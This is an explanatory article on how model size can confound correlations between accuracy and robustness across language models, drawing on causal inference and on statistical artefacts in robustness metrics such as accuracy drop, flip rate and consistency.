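# Model size as a confounder in correlations between robustness and accuracy across language models

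## Accuracy, robustness and size in language models

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. Researchers compare language models by giving many of them the same test and scoring each one. Two common scores are accuracy, which is how often a model is right, and robustness, which is how well its answers hold up when somebody changes the question. Researchers who have both scores for twenty or thirty models can plot one against the other and compute a correlation, which is called a cross-model correlation because each point on the plot is one model.

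A correlation between accuracy and robustness across language models does not by itself show that changing one affects the other. The models also differ in other ways, most visibly in size, which may affect both scores. Many readers nevertheless take a positive correlation to mean that accuracy brings robustness, and a negative one as a sign of a trade-off, in which a change that raises one score lowers the other.

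### Parameters and families

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Model size is the count of them, usually in billions, so that "7B" means seven billion. The range is enormous. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, tested 28 models whose published sizes run from 0.35 billion to 175 billion, a factor of 500. The open models in a more recent comparison, by Foster, McGillivray and colleagues (2026), in *The LALA Benchmark*, run from about 3 billion to 671 billion. With a spread like that, analysts normally enter size as a logarithm, which makes the step from 1 to 10 billion count the same as the step from 10 to 100 billion. (Some models use only a portion of their parameters in each computation, so they have two sizes, total and active. An analyst has to choose one.)

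A model's training recipe is everything its developers choose in making it: the architecture, the size, the data, the optimisation method and the later "post-training" that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. A model family is a set of models that share most of a recipe and differ mainly in size. Meta's Llama 2, released in versions with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, is a typical family.

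### What the two scores measure

Accuracy is the share of test items, in their original form, that a model answers correctly. On multiple-choice tests, guessing sets a floor on accuracy. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) evaluated 34 models on six tests with four options per question, where blind guessing scores about 25%. Average accuracy ranged from 87% for the best model to 24% for the bottom six.

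Robustness is harder to define than accuracy because it is always relative to a particular kind of change. Here is an invented question with the changes researchers most often make to such questions.

| Change | What the model receives | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | A baker makes 12 loaves an hour. How many loaves does she make in 5 hours? | 60 |
| Paraphrase | In one hour a baker turns out 12 loaves. How many has she made after 5 hours? | 60 |
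| Typos and format | A baker maeks 12 loaves an hour . How many loaves does she make in 5 huors ? | 60 |
| Shifted test data | A potter makes 14 bowls an hour. How many bowls does he make in 6 hours? | 84 |
| Adversarial input | The original question plus a string of words that an attacker found by searching for one that makes this model fail | 60 |

Paraphrases and format changes do not change the task. Shifted test data gives the model new items of the same kind. *MGSM-Pro* (2026), for instance, swaps the names and numbers in school mathematics problems, so a memorised answer no longer helps. With adversarial input, someone chooses the change to reduce one particular model's performance as much as possible. This measures the worst case, while the other changes measure something closer to ordinary use.

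Researchers also score the results in several ways. The accuracy drop is accuracy on the original items minus accuracy on the altered ones, so a model that falls from 80% to 74% has a drop of 6 points. Consistency is the share of items on which a model gives the same answer to every version of the question, right or wrong. A model that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent but is right about a quarter of the time on a four-option test.

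Which of two models is more robust can depend on the kind of change made to the test. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) applied several groups of changes to six multiple-choice tests. For each group, they recorded the largest accuracy drop that any one change caused. When they padded the prompt with stray spaces, quotation marks or line breaks, Llama 3.1 8B lost 21.6 points on average and GPT-5 lost 0.8. Under paraphrase, however, Llama lost nothing and GPT-5 lost 5.7 points.

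### Correlation and confounding

The usual measure of correlation is Pearson's coefficient. If xᵢ is the accuracy of model i, yᵢ is its robustness score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all models, then

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √[ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² ]

The correlation coefficient lies between −1 and +1. It is positive when models with above-average accuracy tend to have above-average robustness. Its square is the share of the variation in one score that a linear regression on the other explains. The coefficient does not show what causes the relationship.

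Across the children in a primary school, shoe size correlates strongly with reading skill because older children have bigger feet and read better. Age is a confounder, meaning a variable that affects both things being compared and so creates an association between them, even if neither affects the other. Among children of the same age, most of the correlation disappears.

For language models the suspected picture is the same, with size in the place of age:

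```
              model size
              /        \
             v          v
        accuracy     robustness
```

Accuracy and robustness will correlate even though this diagram has no arrow between them. Six invented models are enough to illustrate this, with robustness measured as consistency under paraphrase.

| Model | Size | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7B | 50% | 60% |
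| B | 7B | 55% | 66% |
| C | 7B | 60% | 60% |
| D | 70B | 75% | 80% |
| E | 70B | 80% | 86% |
| F | 70B | 85% | 80% |

r is exactly 0 among the three small models and among the three large ones, but 0.91 across all six. That correlation comes entirely from the difference between the two size groups.

Model size can also lower the correlation. If extra size raised accuracy but made models easier to attack, the pooled correlation would be negative even if accuracy had no effect on robustness among models of the same size. If accuracy and robustness were positively linked at a given size, the same effect of size could cancel that link and leave a correlation near zero.

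### Why size is the first suspect

The largest model in a typical comparison is hundreds of times the size of the smallest, so even a modest effect of size can add up. Larger models also tend to be more accurate. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) covers 41 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) on a task about characters who hold mistaken beliefs. Accuracy rose by about 8 points with each tenfold increase in parameters. The analysis also included the amount of training data and whether the model had been instruction-tuned, a common form of post-training, and neither had a significant effect.

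Accuracy also rises with size within model families in the figures from Lunardi and colleagues. Gemma 2 scores 43% at 2 billion parameters, 79% at 9 billion and 81% at 27 billion, and Llama 3.1 rises from 61% at 8 billion to 84% at 70 billion. Across families, the larger model is not always more accurate. Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters scores 79%, while Aya Expanse with 32 billion scores 75%. Chen and colleagues likewise found that size predicted accuracy well among models from one developer but unevenly between developers. Foster and colleagues, however, found no significant association between parameter count and scores on expert questions about language and literature, where post-training made a large difference.

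A more mundane reason is that a model's size is usually available. Developers of open-weight models publish it, often in the model's name. Of the 28 models that Chen and colleagues tested, 19 had a published size, while for 17 of them the developer had disclosed nothing about the training data. The missing sizes are mostly those of the strongest commercial models, though, and analysts have to guess them. For GPT-4, Chen and colleagues took a figure from Wikipedia.

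The effect of size on robustness is much less certain than its effect on accuracy. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), an audit of ten models between 1.0 and 7.6 billion parameters, found that size poorly predicts how much accuracy changes when the prompt changes. If size doesn't affect robustness, it can't confound the correlation as a common cause of both, so this needs to be checked for each measure of robustness and each set of models.

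### The claim of a trade-off

The idea that accuracy trades off against robustness comes from image recognition. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) compared 18 classifiers that sort photographs from ImageNet, a large standard collection, into 1,000 classes. The classifiers came from seven architecture families and had between 0.5 and 144 million parameters. The researchers attacked each one by searching for the smallest change to the pixels that would produce a chosen wrong label. A classifier is more robust if an attack needs a larger change.

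AlexNet, the oldest of the 18 and one of the least accurate at 56.9%, needed the most change. NASNet, the most accurate at 82.7%, was the most prone to attack. Su and colleagues fitted a line to the relation and, for one of the attacks, obtained

distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

where distortion is the largest change to any single pixel. Putting in the two accuracies gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet, and each halving of the error rate takes off another 0.02. They concluded that there is "a clear trade-off between accuracy and robustness".

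The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because it used only six of the 18 classifiers, those on the Pareto frontier, which no other classifier beats on both accuracy and robustness. Any such set slopes downward, since a classifier that was both more accurate and more robust than another would have excluded it from the frontier. The choice of points therefore fixed the direction of the line, and the data determined only its steepness. Some classifiers off the frontier did badly on both measures, such as a small MobileNet with 59.1% accuracy that was among the easiest to attack.

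Size does not explain the pattern here. AlexNet has 60 million parameters and Inception-ResNet-v2 has 56 million, yet their accuracies are 56.9% and 80.4%. Su and colleagues judged architecture more important to robustness than size. They also noticed that within three of the families, the deeper versions were slightly harder to attack by the largest-pixel measure. In one of these families, the ResNets, accuracy also rose with depth, from 75.6% to 77.8%, so robustness and accuracy increased together, contrary to the fitted line.

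A few months earlier, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, had proved that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy exists in a simple artificial classification task. Both papers were about adversarial changes to the input, but people who test language models now tend to use "robustness" more broadly.

The same claim has been made about newer systems. In *Perception Without Engagement*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models that handle both video and text. They gave each model a clip and a list of events, and asked which events caused the last one. Then they added plausible but fabricated causes. They measured fragility by the flip rate, which is the share of initially correct items on which a model switched to the fabricated causes. In their table of results, the correlation between the original score and the flip rate is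 about 0.83, so the better models were more easily misled. The correlation is nearly the same among the twelve models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, whose sizes barely differ, so parameter count does not explain it.

### The opposite claim

For text-only models, the more common claim today is that more accurate models are also more robust. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that robustness emerges naturally once a model masters a task, and suggest that researchers could put less effort into measuring it separately. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) reports that the share of questions a model gets right in every paraphrase generally rises with its ordinary accuracy, and concludes that "stronger models tend to be more robust". Romanou and colleagues disagree, treating robustness as a separate property that average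 performance does not reveal. In their results, GPT-5 had high accuracy but also some of the larger drops.

Lunardi and colleagues correlated language models' accuracy with their consistency under paraphrase, treating each model's result on each test as one data point. The correlation was negative (r = −0.51) for models with up to 15 billion parameters and positive (r = +0.79) for those with 16 to 150 billion. Whether a study finds a trade-off between accuracy and robustness could therefore depend on the sizes of the models it tests.

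Part of the negative figure probably comes from models that could not do the tests at all. Four of the small models have the same accuracies as one another on all six tests, each close to 25%, as would be expected if they all picked the same option every time.

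## Which causal question is being asked

Lunardi and colleagues took the positive correlation among their larger models as a sign that "as models become larger" they also become more robust to rewording. But in their plot of consistency against accuracy, size is used only to sort the points into two groups. A buyer might infer from the same plot that any accurate model will answer consistently. A developer might expect extra training on exam questions to improve consistency along with accuracy. These are different claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

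People use plots of this kind to support at least four claims. Three are causal, meaning they concern a treatment (something a developer could change) and an outcome that may change as a result. Adjusting for size means comparing models of the same size, either directly or with a formula that approximates that comparison.

| Claim | Treatment | Outcome | Held fixed | Adjust for size? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
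| Prediction: accuracy predicts robustness in new models | None | Robustness | Nothing | Only if it improves the prediction |
| Size: making a model larger changes its robustness | Number of parameters | Robustness | The rest of the recipe | No |
| Training: a change that raises accuracy also changes robustness | One named change to the recipe | Accuracy and robustness | The rest of the recipe, including size | Yes, if models with and without the change differ in size |
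| Trade-off: at a fixed size, raising accuracy lowers robustness | Any of a stated set of changes that leave size alone | Accuracy and robustness | Size and any other stated resources | Yes |

An analysis of the claim about size cannot adjust for size, because the total effect of size is everything that follows from making a model larger, and comparing models of equal size removes all of it. Developers rarely change the parameter count alone. They usually lower the learning rate for a larger model and often train it on more text, so a researcher has to state whether those changes count as part of the treatment.

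The claim that accuracy and robustness trade off against each other is broader than the claim that one kind of training raises accuracy and lowers robustness. Even if the second claim is true, another change might improve both scores at the same model size and compute.

### Potential outcomes

A causal claim compares what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Statisticians write Y(a) for the potential outcome, which is the outcome under treatment a. For a hypothetical 7B model with a consistency of 66%, Y(7B) is 66%, and Y(70B) is the consistency the same training recipe would have produced at 70B parameters. If nobody trained the larger version, Y(70B) is unknown, no matter how thoroughly researchers test the smaller one.

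König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply this idea to training recipes. They write ψ for a recipe, a for a change to it and ∅ for no change, and define the recipe-specific treatment effect as

τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

where y is any outcome and E is the average over the random variation between training runs. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a 7B model (trains it further on a small, chosen dataset) using paraphrased questions. Three such runs give consistencies of 70%, 72% and 74%, and three runs of the unchanged recipe give 64%, 65% and 66%. The estimated effect on consistency is 72 − 65 = 7 points. If average accuracy over the same runs went from 58% to 57%, the effect on accuracy would be −1 point.

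In this notation, the size claim is that τ(more parameters, robustness; ψ) is not zero. The training claim is that, for the same change a, τ(a, accuracy; ψ) is positive and τ(a, robustness; ψ) is not zero. The trade-off claim is that every change in the stated set that has a positive effect on accuracy has a negative effect on robustness. The prediction claim is about E[robustness | accuracy], the average robustness of models that happen to have a given accuracy, and contains no τ.

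The ψ in the formula matters because the same change can have different effects on different models. Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, trained models on a card game and tested them on an altered version of it. Fine-tuning on worked examples reduced performance on the altered game, and reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, then recovered some of the loss. Performance rose from 9.0% to 15.4% for an 11-billion-parameter Llama and from 17.1% to 19.7% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen. Reinforcement learning could not restore performance when the earlier fine-tuning had overfitted severely. *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026), which studies models that check mathematical solutions step by step, also found that the effect of fine-tuning on robustness depends on the model.

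An average over many recipes can hide differences between model families. If a change adds 8 points of robustness in one family and removes 6 in another, the average effect is +1 point, which is wrong for both.

### Why accuracy is not a treatment

Accuracy can replace y in the formula for τ, but not a, because a developer cannot directly set a model's accuracy to, say, 80%. The developer can only change accuracy through other interventions, such as enlarging the model, training it on more text, or training it on questions like those in the test. These interventions may affect robustness differently, so "the effect of accuracy on robustness" is ambiguous unless the intervention is specified.

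*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning* (2026), for example, fine-tunes code-writing models in two ways, on ordinary data and on deliberately altered data. Accuracy here is the share of programming problems a model solves on its first attempt. Relative degradation is the share of that accuracy the model loses when the problems are altered, so lower is better.

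| Version | Average accuracy | Average relative degradation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 26.1% | 78.2% |
| Fine-tuned on ordinary data | 30.9% | 12.8% |
| Fine-tuned on altered data | 29.9% | 8.2% |

Both kinds of fine-tuning raised both accuracy and robustness. But the version trained on altered data is more robust and 1 point less accurate than the version trained on ordinary data. So whether higher accuracy goes with more or less robustness depends on which two versions one compares.

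Epidemiologists have argued over a similar problem for years. In their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), Hernán and Robins imagine that Zeus gains 20 kilograms by the age of 40. If he gains the weight by exercising less, he dies of a heart attack at 49, but if he gains it by eating more, he is still alive at 50. So "gains 20 kilograms" is too vague to define what would have happened to him. They recommend describing the experiment one would ideally run, including how it would change the person's weight.

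*Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* objects that this requirement would stop researchers from treating obesity or high blood pressure as causes, which they have long done successfully. In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl argues that the effect of obesity itself is meaningful, even though the side effects of diets and exercise make it harder to measure. *Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* quotes a practical test from earlier work. If several treatments that reduce weight by different mechanisms bring similar improvements in health, then the weight loss itself may be responsible.

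A researcher could run the same test on language models by raising accuracy in several unrelated ways and measuring robustness each time. The code-writing models don't clearly pass this test, since the smaller gain in accuracy came with the larger gain in robustness. Accuracy is also a less plausible cause than obesity. Body fat acts on the heart, but a model's score on the original questions doesn't affect its answers to the paraphrases, because both come from the same parameters. Someone who believes that accuracy brings robustness probably has in mind an underlying skill that improves both, and it would be better to name a kind of training that develops that skill.

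### Exchangeability

Few researchers can afford to train a 70B model twice, so most run observational studies that compare models as their developers released them. Whether such a comparison reveals a causal effect depends on how the models came to differ. The example below uses twenty invented models, some of which were fine-tuned on paraphrased questions.

| Size | Without paraphrase training | With paraphrase training |
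|---|---|---|
| 7B | 8 models, average consistency 60% | 2 models, average consistency 64% |
| 70B | 2 models, average consistency 80% | 8 models, average consistency 84% |

On average, the models with paraphrase training score 80% and the others 64%, a difference of 16 points. At either size, the difference is only 4 points, so most of the 16-point gap comes from model size rather than the training.

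The condition that fails in the raw comparison is exchangeability. In symbols it is

Y(a) ⊥ A for every treatment a

where A is the treatment a model actually received and ⊥ means "is independent of". In words, the models that had paraphrase training would, without it, have had the same average consistency as the models that never had it. That is implausible here, since most of them are ten times as large. The weaker condition Y(a) ⊥ A | L, called conditional exchangeability, requires this only among models with the same value of L. With size as L, it may hold.

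For the size claim, A is size itself. Exchangeability then requires that the 70B models, had their developers built them at 7B, would have been as consistent as the 7B models that exist. A developer who can pay for a 70B model can probably also pay for better data and more careful post-training, so this is doubtful. (Release date causes similar trouble, because newer models differ from older ones in much besides size.)

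Exchangeability cannot be checked in data because it concerns outcomes nobody has observed, such as how consistent the 70B models would have been at 7B. Hernán and Robins point out that measuring more variables can make the assumption more believable, but not testable.

### Overlap

A comparison at equal size also needs models to compare. The condition is called overlap, or positivity:

P(A = a | L = l) > 0 for every treatment a and every value l that occurs

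If L is size, each size must include some models with paraphrase training and some without. Unlike exchangeability, this condition can often be checked by counting. The twenty invented models meet it, though two of the four groups have only two models each. *Causal assumptions*, a set of course notes from Oxford, gives a stricter version that requires each probability to exceed a fixed positive number, because estimates from nearly empty groups are very noisy.

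The large and small models that Lunardi and colleagues tested overlap little in accuracy. Eight models have more than 15 billion total parameters, and all eight average at least 72% accuracy, while the smaller models range from 24% to 79%. These figures exclude GPT-4o mini, whose size OpenAI has not published. Five small models and three large ones fall between 72% and 79%. Outside that range, any estimate that separates accuracy from size depends on extrapolating a fitted line to models that the study did not include.

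### The back-door criterion

Choosing what to adjust for requires a view of what affects what. Pearl (1995), in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*, gave a rule that works on a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. To estimate the effect of X on Y, it is enough to adjust for a set of variables Z if

1. X does not affect any variable in Z, directly or indirectly, and
2. Z blocks every path between X and Y that has an arrow pointing into X.

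The paths in the second condition are "back doors", through which X and Y can be associated without X affecting Y. Including a common cause in Z blocks the path that runs through it. (Adjusting for a variable that two others affect can open a path instead.) If both conditions hold, then

P(y | set X to x) = Σ P(y | x, z) · P(z)

where the sum runs over the values z of Z. The formula takes the results at each size and weights them by how common that size is among all the models, whichever training they had.

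In the invented example, suppose developers give paraphrase training mainly to large models because they are large. The diagram then contains the path

paraphrase training ← size → consistency

and size meets both conditions. Half of the twenty models are 7B and half are 70B, so the formula gives ½ · 64 + ½ · 84 = 74% with the training and ½ · 60 + ½ · 80 = 70% without it. The effect is 4 points.

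In the size claim, the roles are reversed and size is the cause. The 70B models average 83.2% and the 7B models 60.8%. On this diagram, the 22.4-point difference is the total effect of size, including the benefit of the extra paraphrase training that larger models receive. Adjusting for that training would give 20 points, the effect of size with training held fixed. If developers' budgets had instead determined both size and training, 20 would be the right answer and 22.4 would be confounded. The twenty scores would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which is correct. When the question is the total effect of size, the adjustment set Z must exclude accuracy because size affects it.

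When accuracy is the treatment, it is also hard to satisfy both the criterion and overlap. Every part of the recipe that affects both accuracy and robustness opens a back-door path between them, so Z would have to include nearly the whole recipe. König and colleagues assume, reasonably, that a complete recipe determines a model's scores up to some random variation. Accuracy would therefore barely vary among models with the same recipe, and overlap would fail.

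Anyone can check whether Z satisfies the criterion in a given diagram, but that check doesn't show whether the diagram is right. As Pearl notes, a diagram's assumptions lie in its missing arrows, each of which means that one thing does not affect another. Data can sometimes contradict a diagram by showing a correlation that it rules out, but several diagrams may fit the same data.

### Why more models may not help

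Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation*, distinguish identification from estimation, which analysts often confuse. An effect is identifiable if the observed data, together with stated assumptions, allow only one value for it. Estimation means getting close to that value with a limited sample, and it gets easier with more data. If an effect isn't identifiable, more data only makes the wrong number more precise. Their example is an automatic judge that favours long answers. Running it on more answers gives a better estimate of what the judge prefers but doesn't show what users prefer.

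Two hypothetical examples show how this can happen with model size. Let S be the logarithm of model size, R robustness, B the developer's budget, and e random noise.

- World 1: R = 0.8 · S + e
- World 2: S = B and R = 0.8 · B + e

A researcher who records only S and R sees the same scatter plot in both worlds, even with a million models. Yet raising S by one unit raises R by 0.8 in World 1 and has no effect in World 2, because robustness there depends only on the budget. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) states as a formal proposition that observational data do not determine the results of interventions without causal assumptions.

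An experiment can distinguish a causal effect from confounding if the researcher sets the variable rather than selecting cases that already have the desired value. *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks* (2026) compares the two approaches by training language models on text generated by small random machines. In one condition, the researchers keep only text that has a chosen property, which also favours the machines that tend to produce it. In the other, they impose the property regardless of which machine generates the text. Selecting the 70B models from a public list resembles the first condition, because it also selects the developers who could afford to train them.

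### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues sort the ways a study can go wrong into four kinds, borrowed from the social sciences. Statistical validity concerns whether a finite sample gives a reliable estimate, which makes a correlation across nine models suspect. Internal validity concerns whether the association is a causal effect. External validity concerns whether an effect found for some recipes holds for the recipe of interest. Construct validity concerns whether the treatment and outcome in the study match those in the question. For example, a researcher who wants to know what mathematics does in pretraining, the long first stage of training, but can only fine-tune a finished model on it, may be measuring a different effect.

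König and colleagues object to observational studies mainly on grounds of internal validity, because a causal reading depends on strong assumptions that the data cannot test. Statistical validity is often poor too, since few large models are well documented. Pooling many families gives a larger sample but weakens external validity somewhat, because the result is an average over recipes that may respond differently. König and colleagues see no special threat to construct validity unless the study also uses substitute measures. That is perhaps too generous for robustness, because they set aside whether a benchmark measures what people take it to measure, and the many measures of robustness disagree.

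They also remark that researchers have made surprisingly little use of causal methods for removing confounding, and suspect that missing data is part of the reason. An analyst can't adjust for training data that a developer has kept secret. Small controlled experiments, by contrast, can establish that a change had an effect on a 1B model, but not whether it would have the same effect on a 90B model.

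### When prediction is enough

Accuracy can still be a good predictor of how models will do on reworded questions. Lunardi and colleagues ranked their models by accuracy on the original questions and again by accuracy on paraphrases. The two rankings agreed closely on all six tests, with a Kendall's rank correlation above 0.9, although most models did worse on the paraphrases (28 of 34 on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge). *Same Question, Different Answers* also found that average accuracy on paraphrases closely tracks original accuracy. Of two models, the one with the higher original score will therefore usually do better on reworded questions.

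The six invented models of the previous section, three at 7B and three at 70B, show how such a prediction can be right while a causal claim is wrong. The regression line through them rises by 0.72 points of consistency for each point of accuracy. For a new 70B model with 80% accuracy, the line predicts a consistency of 81%, close to the 82% average of the three existing 70B models. If a developer fine-tunes the 7B model with 50% accuracy until it reaches 60%, the line predicts a gain of about 7 points in consistency. But the existing 7B model with 60% accuracy is no more consistent than the one with 50%, so there is little reason to expect a gain.

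Even prediction alone depends on new models resembling the old ones. If developers learn to build 7B models with 80% accuracy, the line will predict 81% consistency for them too. But if consistency depends on size, their consistency will stay near 62%, the average of the existing 7B models.

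## Robustness measures that are tied to accuracy by their formula

Researchers compute many robustness scores from accuracy, so part of the correlation between robustness and accuracy comes from the formula. Because this part can appear even among models of the same size, adjusting for size will not reliably remove it.

### The accuracy drop

Let A be a model's accuracy on the original questions and P its accuracy on the altered ones. The drop, A − P, contains A, so a model that scores well on the original questions partly by luck will tend to have a large drop. To see how much correlation this produces, suppose that A and P both have standard deviation s across models and that they correlate at r. Then

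covariance of A and A − P = s² − r·s² = s²(1 − r)

variance of A − P = s² + s² − 2r·s² = 2s²(1 − r)

Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

corr(A, A − P) = s²(1 − r) / [s · s√(2(1 − r))] = √[(1 − r)/2]

Suppose accuracy varies equally across models on the original and perturbed test sets, and the two accuracies have correlation r. The correlation between original accuracy and the drop in accuracy is then √((1 − r)/2), which is 0.22 when r is 0.9 and 0.71 when r is 0. This correlation is never negative, so the more accurate models will seem to lose more, which can look like a trade-off between accuracy and robustness.

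Medical researchers have run into the same problem. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* reports that many trials of blood-pressure drugs seemed to show a larger benefit in patients who started with very high pressure, but that this pattern disappeared under more suitable analyses.

Clifton and Clifton (2019), in *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score*, give the formula for unequal spreads. Written for the accuracy drop, it is

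corr(A, A − P) = (s_A − r·s_P) / √(s_A² + s_P² − 2r·s_A·s_P)

When r is high, a small difference in spread can change the sign of the correlation. With r = 0.99, the correlation is +0.65 if the altered accuracies are 90% as spread out as the original ones, and −0.50 if they are 110% as spread out.

Clifton and Clifton call such correlations "purely a statistical artefact". Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, think this goes too far. They study stroke recovery, where the patients with the worst initial impairment seem to recover the most. They argue that a change in the spread of scores is itself evidence that something real happened. They describe the statistician P. D. Oldham's test, which correlates the change with the average of the first and second scores instead of with the first score.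 That correlation is zero exactly when the two sets of scores have equal spread. They acknowledge that the test can mislead, because a floor or ceiling on the scale can also change the spread.

### Floors, points and percentages

The floor matters a great deal in Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They tested 23 models, from about 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, on MMLU questions in which another model had replaced words with synonyms. The correlation between the accuracy drop and the logarithm of model size was 0.84, and they took this as a sign that larger models are less robust on this test.

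In these results, the drop correlates even more strongly with original accuracy, at 0.94. Chance variation in the scores can't be the main reason, because original and altered accuracy correlate at 0.998. If both were equally spread out, the drop would correlate with original accuracy at only 0.03. But the altered accuracies are less spread out (a standard deviation of 16.3 points against 18.9), in large part because of the weakest models. Models that are already guessing have little accuracy to lose. The three models below 40% accuracy lost 2.7, 0.9 and 0 points, while the other 20 lost between 5.7 and 10.2.

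Suppose a language model can answer a share K of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so its accuracy A is K + (1 − K)/4. If rewording makes it guess on a fraction f of the questions it could answer before, its accuracy drops by ¾·f·K. With f at 20% for every model, a model with 40% accuracy loses 3 points and one with 85% loses 12. Accuracy and drop then correlate perfectly, even though each model loses the same fraction of the questions it could answer. Dividing the drop by the accuracy above chance, A − 25%, gives f.

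The choice of unit changes the sign of the correlation among the 20 models that Kostić and colleagues tested with more than 55% accuracy.

| How the loss is expressed | Formula | Correlation with original accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | A − P | +0.66 |
| Share of original accuracy | (A − P) / A | −0.39 |
| Share of accuracy above guessing | (A − P) / (A − 25%) | −0.76 |

All three rows use the same answers from the same models. Oldham's test gives +0.63 for the drop in points, so the first row isn't just luck either. Among these models, the more accurate ones lose more correct answers but a smaller share of their original total. This is weak evidence that larger models are fragile. The other two tests that Kostić and colleagues used, reading comprehension and open-ended clinical questions, have no options to guess from, and larger models had smaller drops on both (r = −0.47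 and −0.67).

The synonyms may also have made some questions harder, particularly for knowledgeable models. In one question about Abraham Maslow, the correct option changed from "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities", so knowing the standard term helped less.

Ratios have problems of their own. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured 15 models working as agents, meaning that they use tools to carry out tasks. Their robustness score is

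min(P / A, 1)

Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. But because the score is capped at 1, a chance drop in accuracy after rewording lowers it, while a chance gain can't raise it above 1. These chance differences are larger relative to accuracy when accuracy is low. For example, suppose rewording has no effect on two agents, and each attempts 100 tasks once in the original wording and once reworded. If every task has the same chance of success, the agent with 50% accuracy will average about 0.94 on this score and the agent with 90% about 0.98. Repeated runs, which Rabanser and colleagues used, shrink the gap. They also report that most models scored close to the maximum when tools failed or data formats changed, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. They acknowledge that their choice of how to normalise for capability is subjective.

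### Scoring only the items a model first got right

Another common method is to take the questions a model answered correctly and count how many it gets wrong after the change. This tests each model on a different set of questions, though the method seems fair because a model can't lose a correct answer it never gave.

Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard questions, and altering the questions makes any model lose 2% of its correct answers on the easy ones and 20% on the hard ones. Model X answers only the easy questions correctly, so it loses 1 of its 50 correct answers, or 2%. Model Y answers all the easy questions and 40 of the hard ones correctly, so it loses 1 easy and 8 hard answers out of 90, or 10%. Y seems five times as fragile as X, even though it answers 81 altered questions correctly and X answers 49.

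Guessing has the opposite effect, making a weaker model appear fragile even if rewording doesn't change what it can do. Under the guessing model above, half the correct answers of a model with 40% accuracy are lucky guesses, compared with about 6% at 85% accuracy. A model that guesses afresh on the altered version will lose three-quarters of its lucky guesses.

The flip rate that Liang and colleagues used for video models is tied to accuracy by its formula. It rose with accuracy, and some of that rise could come from harder questions that only the better models had initially answered correctly. Comparing models only on questions they all answered correctly would remove this problem but leave only the easier part of the test.

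### Consistency and its chance baseline

Calculating consistency requires no subtraction and no knowledge of the right answer. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues chose it as their main measure to keep robustness and accuracy as separate as possible. They gave nine open-weight models 100 questions from each of six datasets, with tasks ranging from judging film reviews to answering graduate-level science questions. Each question came in 24 versions, combining two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise conditions (one without noise) and two temperatures (settings that control how random a model's output is). Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across all 24 versions.

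Each point in that regression is one model on one dataset. Average accuracy is 97% on the film reviews and 45% on the graduate-level questions, and about 87% of the variance in accuracy lies between datasets, so the regression mostly compares easy tasks with hard ones. That suits the paper's argument about mastering tasks, but it is weaker evidence on whether the more accurate of two models is more robust on the same task. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, but one was consistent on 78% of the questions and the other on 56%.

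Near perfect accuracy, the formula forces consistency up. If a model gives different answers to two versions of a question, at least one of them must be wrong. With 24 versions and an average accuracy of a across them,

consistency ≥ 1 − 24 · (1 − a)

At 99% accuracy, consistency must be at least 76%. At 95%, the bound has vanished, and any consistency from 0 to 100% is possible.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues compared their results with a chance baseline of a²⁴, the probability that a model with accuracy a answers all 24 versions of a question correctly if its answers are independent. This is about 29% at 95% accuracy and under 1% at 80%. On the film reviews, the baseline was between 33% and 54%, while the models were consistent on 81% to 94% of the questions. They concluded that the models were much more robust than high accuracy alone would make them.

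However, the baseline is too easy to beat because it treats every question as equally hard. A model that is always right on 95% of the questions and always wrong in the same way on the rest has 95% accuracy and 100% consistency. Some questions are harder than others for most models, and that alone lifts them above the baseline. Beating it shows that a model tends to succeed on the same questions each time, which is not surprising.

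As a check, the paper also used two other measures, the spread of a question's scores across versions and the relative drop, which gave similar trends. The type of change explained at most about 0.5% of the variance in scores, so the paper treats the changes as interchangeable noise. But average accuracy can stay about the same while many individual answers change, if similar numbers switch from wrong to right and from right to wrong.

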